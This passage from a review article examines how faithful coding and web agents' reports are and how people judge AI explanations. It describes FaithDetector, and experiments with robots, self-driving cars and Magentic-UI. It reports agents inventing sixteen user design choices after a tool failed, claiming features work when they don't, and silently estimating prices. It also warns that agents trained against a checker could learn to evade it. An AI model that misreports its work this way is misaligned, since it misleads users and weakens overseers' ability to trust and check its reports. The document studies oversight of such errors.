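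Transluce's instructions to its judge come closest to a test for deceit. Under them, the judge counts a claim as flagrant if the agent wrote in its reasoning that the claim was false but made it anyway. Honest mistakes, such as misreading an ambiguous test result, don't count. But the judge also counts entirely invented claims as flagrant, even without any sign that the agent knew they were false.

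One of their examples shows why the 1.8% can't serve as a rate of deceit. An agent had to interview a user about the design of a feature, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen blank answers. After each one, the agent named in its reasoning a choice that the user had supposedly made. It then saved these choices in a file for other agents to follow. The user, who had never seen a question, was baffled. The agent had invented every choice but described them all as real in its reasoning, so the log contains no evidence that it meant to mislead anyone. None of these studies provides a rate of deceit.

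### Checking reports automatically

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read the log for users who won't. It receives the report and everything that happened before it, picks out the claims it can check, and compares each with the log. It uses the taxonomy of disputed claims to decide what to look for, such as evidence from an older version of the code. For each claim, it returns a verdict, a reason and the relevant excerpts.

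The researchers compared it with a baseline that used the same model and records but was told only to find any unfaithful claims in the report. They scored both on 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports, using their own labels as the correct answers. The counts in the table were calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 (87%) | 289 (60%) |
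| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 (2%) | 78 (4%) |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. The improvement is large, and a user would benefit most from the 132 additional unfaithful claims that FaithDetector caught. In one of these, an agent claimed that a list loaded more entries as the user scrolled, but the user had to press a button.

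The cause of the improvement is less clear. FaithDetector had the taxonomy but also instructions to check the claims one by one, while the baseline could stop after finding a few problems. A baseline that checked every claim without the taxonomy would separate the two explanations.

The scores cover only claims that the researchers could settle from the records, and the claims they left out are probably the hardest for a program to judge too. In the pull-request case, a checker would need to know which branch the pull request was tracking, but the log may not contain this if the agent never looked it up before writing "Done". Yang and colleagues also warn that the detector may share some errors with their labels, which would make it look more accurate than it is. All the sessions came from SWE-chat, so the detector's performance on private company code is unknown.

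This is still much better evidence for automatic checking than Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich obtained with Claude Haiku 4.5, whose verdicts they could not rely on. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the models, the claims and the rules for accepting a claim differed. But they suggest that anyone using a language model as a checker should first test it against human judgements, as both teams did.

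Developers might also want to use such a checker to train agents, but Yang and colleagues identify two risks. An agent could learn to write false claims that the checker fails to catch. If the score only penalises false claims, an agent could also learn to say as little as possible, such as "I made some changes", to avoid being wrong. They propose giving an evaluator three reports on the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious, and checking that only the accurate one gets a high score for reporting. For the plugin that hung, the accurate report would say that the plugin had passed a test with a stand-in program and that nobody had yet tried it in the real one.

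## How people judge accounts that may be wrong

FaithDetector can flag a false claim in a coding agent's report, but most accounts reach people without such a check, so readers have to decide for themselves how much to believe. They may act on a false account, or lose the benefit of the agent's work by rejecting a correct one. Four experiments measured how people's judgements change with the form or accuracy of an account.

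### Trust, understanding and reliance

*Trust* is a person's belief that an agent will do its task well. *Understanding* is knowledge of how the agent behaves. Testers can check it by asking the person to predict the agent's next action. *Reliance* is what the person does with the agent, such as accepting its answer, merging its code or leaving it in control of a car.

People can have trust, understanding or reliance without the other two. A passenger may trust a car completely and have no idea why it brakes. A developer who has no time to write code herself may merge code from an agent she doesn't trust. A researcher who measured only trust would overestimate the passenger's understanding and underestimate the developer's reliance.

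Ratings of understanding have a similar weakness, as the Frogger study showed, because they measure only whether people feel they understand. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019), for example, participants rated the statement "I understand how the robot makes decisions".

People may not notice changes in their own trust. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) had participants supervise a robot while doing another task. This dual-task design revealed changes in trust that the participants didn't report in a survey. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommends combining a trust scale with a measure of behaviour, such as whether people follow the robot's advice.

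More trust isn't always better, because people can trust a robot more than its trustworthiness warrants. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) calls this *overtrust*, and calls the opposite mismatch *undertrust*. To find out whether an explanation causes either, a researcher has to compare people's trust with how well the robot performs.

### A robot that opens medicine bottles

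In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) taught a two-armed robot to open medicine bottles, some with safety caps. It learned from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with force sensors, since video doesn't show how hard someone is pressing on a cap. One part of the robot's software plans the sequence of actions, and another predicts the next action from the forces on the gripper.

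The researchers divided 150 students into five groups. Everyone watched the same two videos, one in which the robot opened a bottle and one in which it failed. One group received no explanation. The other groups each saw a live display of the planner's steps, a live display of the forces, both displays, or a short text at the end of each video. One text described the key actions as three pushes and three twists of the cap.

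Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle. Afterwards they watched a new video without explanation and repeatedly predicted the robot's next action from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Explanation | Average trust | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Text | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| Force display | 75.7 | 54.1% |
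| Planner display | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Both displays | 82.6 | 64.4% |

Compared with no explanation, the two displays together raised trust by about 0.6 standard deviations and correct predictions by about 0.85 standard deviations. The text had almost no effect on trust, but it improved prediction by a little over half a standard deviation. The text group's predictions were not significantly worse than those of the groups with the planner display.

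Edmonds and colleagues treat prediction as a second measure of trust and conclude that summary text is an ineffective way to gain trust. If prediction measures understanding instead, the text helped people understand the robot but did not make them trust it more.

The rating of 70 may have been the better outcome. Participants had seen the robot fail in one of two attempts, yet even the group without an explanation rated it 72. The experiment gives no reason to think that 83 was closer to the robot's real ability than 70, so the displays may have produced overtrust.

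The comparison is also an unfair test of words against pictures. The displays followed the robot step by step, whereas the researchers wrote the text and showed it at the end. A running commentary, like the one RONAR produces for the Stretch robot, would be a better comparison. The prediction test also used the same bottle as the first videos, so participants may have done well by remembering the order of the actions.

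The force display did not significantly improve either measure, even though the software that used forces did better on its own than the planner did on the bottle with the most complex lock. The information that matters most to a robot's success may therefore be of little use to someone trying to understand the robot.

### Faith in numbers

In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) compared how people with and without training in AI judge an agent's explanations. They used the same three kinds of robot as the Frogger group's 2017 experiment: one that gave human-style reasons, one that announced its actions and one that displayed the numbers behind its moves. This time the robots had to cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava.

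All three robots followed the same successful route, because the researchers had recorded one trained agent and reused its moves. Any difference in how capable the robots seemed therefore came from how they communicated. Participants judged each robot's confidence, intelligence, understandability and friendliness, and said whether they would give it a second chance.

Both groups trusted the numbers more than was warranted, and the people with AI training were more likely to do so. The numbers were the most faithful of the three accounts, but an agent that had learned incorrectly would display its values just as precisely.

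Ehsan and colleagues attribute this faith partly to mental shortcuts, such as taking the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. In the 2017 experiment, people were least satisfied with the robot that displayed numbers. People can therefore dislike an explanation and still trust it too much. Training in AI doesn't seem to prevent this, which matters because developers often judge explanations on behalf of users who lack that training.

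The two groups also had different ideas of what makes an explanation human-like, although both valued that quality. A single average rating of human-likeness, such as the one for the Frogger rationales, could hide this disagreement. The study varied the kind of explanation but not its accuracy, so it didn't test how people respond to errors.

### Wrong explanations for good driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, varied accuracy directly. In their online experiment, 232 people watched simulated videos of a self-driving car, each 10 to 30 seconds long. The car spoke its explanations aloud and displayed them on its dashboard. For every scene there were three versions with identical driving:

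| Version | Example, when the car brakes for a pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Accurate | "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." |
| Wrong reason | "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road." |
| Wrong action and reason | "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road." |

Each participant saw all three versions of nine scenes in random order and answered questions after every video. They answered three of the questions on a scale from 0 to 10, and for the fourth they said whether they would rather rely on the car or take control themselves. The researchers later dropped three of the 27 scenes because the car had not driven perfectly in them.

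| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All the differences between versions were statistically significant. Satisfaction with the explanation fell when the explanation was wrong. Confidence in the driving (last row) also fell, which is surprising because the car drove equally well every time. After allowing for differences between people and scenes, a wrong reason lowered this confidence by 1.46 points, and an explanation that got both the action and the reason wrong lowered it by 2.29.

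Some of the wrong actions would have caused a crash if the car had really carried them out. These reduced confidence in the driving by 0.45 points more than harmless ones, such as a wrong turn.

Whether this loss of confidence is reasonable depends on how the car produces its explanations. If the explanation comes from the same perception system that steers the car, calling a pedestrian a cyclist is a warning sign. If a separate network writes the text, as in Kim and colleagues' 2018 system, the mistake may reveal little about the driving. Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators for the two systems, to reassure passengers that a car with a faulty explanation can still drive. They acknowledge that separate indicators would be misleading if the systems were connected.

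A real passenger would probably react less strongly than the participants in this experiment did. Participants saw the same scene with one correct explanation and two incorrect ones, so two thirds of the explanations were wrong and the mistakes were easy to spot. No participant was in a moving car or could take the wheel, so the second row of the table shows a stated preference, not actual reliance. The participants were also young, with an average age of 23.6, and almost three quarters were women.

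The mistakes lowered people's opinion of the car they had just watched, but barely changed their attitude to self-driving cars in general. Their answers to a questionnaire about trust in self-driving cars were much the same before and after the videos, except that afterwards they felt they understood the cars' decisions less well.

### Wrong answers from a reasonable process

The passengers in Kaufman and colleagues' videos could see the road, but someone who leaves a language-model agent to search the web usually sees only its answer and a *trace*, a record of its steps with text and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors with a trace. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

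In the first study, participants used the agent for several tasks at once. One task was to compare the price of annual aquarium passes for a family with that of daily tickets. In six of the 12 attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. In another task, the log recorded three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

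Some people relied on the agent despite their doubts. One noticed that it was not using the aquarium's official website, which seemed to defeat the purpose, but then said, "I'm just gonna trust it." A count of accepted answers would class this person as trusting the agent, but a good questionnaire might not.

The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist gave the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each figure comes from only 23 judgements, and the tasks differed between the types of summary, so the ranking is uncertain.

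Participants who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process seemed logical, or that it was what they would have done themselves. But a sensible plan can still lead to a wrong answer if one step goes badly, and such errors are hard to see in a flowchart, which mainly shows the plan.

### A better display and the same missed errors

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the checklist. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with links to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original display. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use a browser to check it.

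The counts in the table follow from the percentages and averages in the paper.

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

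Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because people stopped rejecting two correct answers. They recognised the same number of wrong answers as before.

The researchers report the changes in standard deviations, using Hedges' g, and treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Accuracy rose by 0.18 and average confidence by 0.56. Among people who accepted a wrong answer, confidence rose by 0.85.

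With the original display, people were much less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the correct ones, which could have led them to check an answer before acting on it. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both.

This pattern is worrying, but the evidence for it is thin. The 0.85 comes from 11 accepted answers in each condition, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88. The intervals for overall accuracy, overall confidence and time saved in recognising errors all include zero. A larger study could show that the interface helps, or that it does more harm than this one suggests.

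The green ticks probably contributed to the false confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's trace, so they ticked a requirement whenever the agent reported it complete. This was realistic, because an automatic version would use the same trace. It also meant that the new interface showed the agent's false claims in a form that was easier to read and looked more official.

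Participants tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. One pointed out that they could verify individual facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly. Several doubted that they would make as much effort in everyday life, where most answers might be right and nobody would ask them to look for mistakes.

### How developers oversee agents

Software developers have more practice at checking, and they can run the code. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) includes questions for developers about how they test an agent's work and what they inspect. It lists possible tools, including manual and automated checks, other agents acting as judges, confidence scores and the agent's own justifications. Some of these are more independent of the agent than others. A test the developer wrote can contradict the agent's report, but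 the agent's justification comes from the same model that made the mistake.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews with 17 developers, who relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of reviewing everything. They also cite a study of four software engineers, who paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details of what their assistant had produced. These samples are small, but the findings match what the employees did with Magentic-UI. Many of them looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only when something in the answer seemed odd.

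Spot checks are a reasonable way to review a long log if the developer chooses what to inspect. But if the agent's report determines where the developer looks, they won't check a false statement that seems normal. They may then discover the mistake only by trying the feature, as some dissatisfied users in the SWE-chat sessions did.

### Explanations fitted to the listener

A robot could make its explanations easier to check by leaving out what the listener already knows. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that lists the facts each user has probably learned, for example that the robot cannot reach every object on the table. A language model extracts these facts from the robot's earlier explanations.

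The system also allows for forgetting. It estimates the probability that the user still remembers a fact as

P = e^(−λt)

where t is the time since the robot last explained the fact and λ sets how fast the user forgets. Suppose λ is 0.05 per day. The probability is then about 70% after a week and 22% after 30 days. If a user asks again after a week why the robot didn't pick up a box, the answer can be one sentence that refers back to the earlier conversation. After a month, it should be longer.

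The best version first wrote a full explanation, then searched the user's list for related facts and shortened the explanation if it found any. Gebellí and colleagues tested it with a kitchen robot and a hospital patrol robot, on topics that were new or familiar to the user, after a gap of a week or a month. They reported that only this version reliably shortened explanations when the user had related knowledge and left them unchanged otherwise.

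These tests used simulated users, so they don't show whether real people would understand the robot better. The method also assumes that whatever the robot tells people is true and that they learn it. If the first explanation was wrong, the system would record the mistake as knowledge and therefore shorten the next explanation, leaving the user fewer details that could reveal the error.

### Do people believe the account or their own eyes?

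These experiments support two views of how people treat accounts. One is that fluent accounts mislead people. The Magentic-UI participants accepted wrong answers because the steps sounded sensible. In Zhang and colleagues' study of 29 people, the statements that readers marked as false had no significant link to the real hallucinations.

The other view is that people largely discount accounts when they can watch the agent. In the bottle experiment, participants who read the text trusted the robot about as much as those who saw only the videos. Rosenthal and Carter found that trust initially differed between people who received an explanation and people who didn't, but the difference faded after they had watched several trials.

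Kaufman and colleagues' participants noticed the mistakes in the explanations and rated the car's driving lower because of them. Their ratings fell as soon as the explanations became inaccurate, even though the driving was the same. These results don't fit well with either the view that inaccurate explanations mislead people or the view that people discount them.

The effort of checking probably explains more than fluency does. Anyone watching the video can see at a glance that what an account calls a cyclist is a pedestrian. A person has to read a long trace or visit the website to discover that an agent guessed a ticket price, which is the work they gave the agent.

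Even people with a clear view of the scene could not detect every false reason. The wrong reasons in the driving videos contradicted what participants could see. But if a car said it had stopped for a visible pedestrian when it had really stopped for a red light, a passenger would have no grounds for objecting. None of the four experiments included errors of this kind.

An account can also help people by giving them reason to doubt the agent. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023), participants worked with a robot that assessed whether places were dangerous. One version had a faulty camera and missed threats that could only be detected by sight. Some participants also learned how confident the robot was or what its sensors had observed. With the faulty robot, participants made better decisions when the explanations were better.

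One participant in the second Magentic-UI study praised the checklist for a similar reason, because it showed what the agent could not find. For the aquarium passes, a line such as "I could not find the child's price, so I estimated it" would show the reader the one number worth checking. But a checklist built from the trace can include that line only if the trace records that the agent estimated the price.
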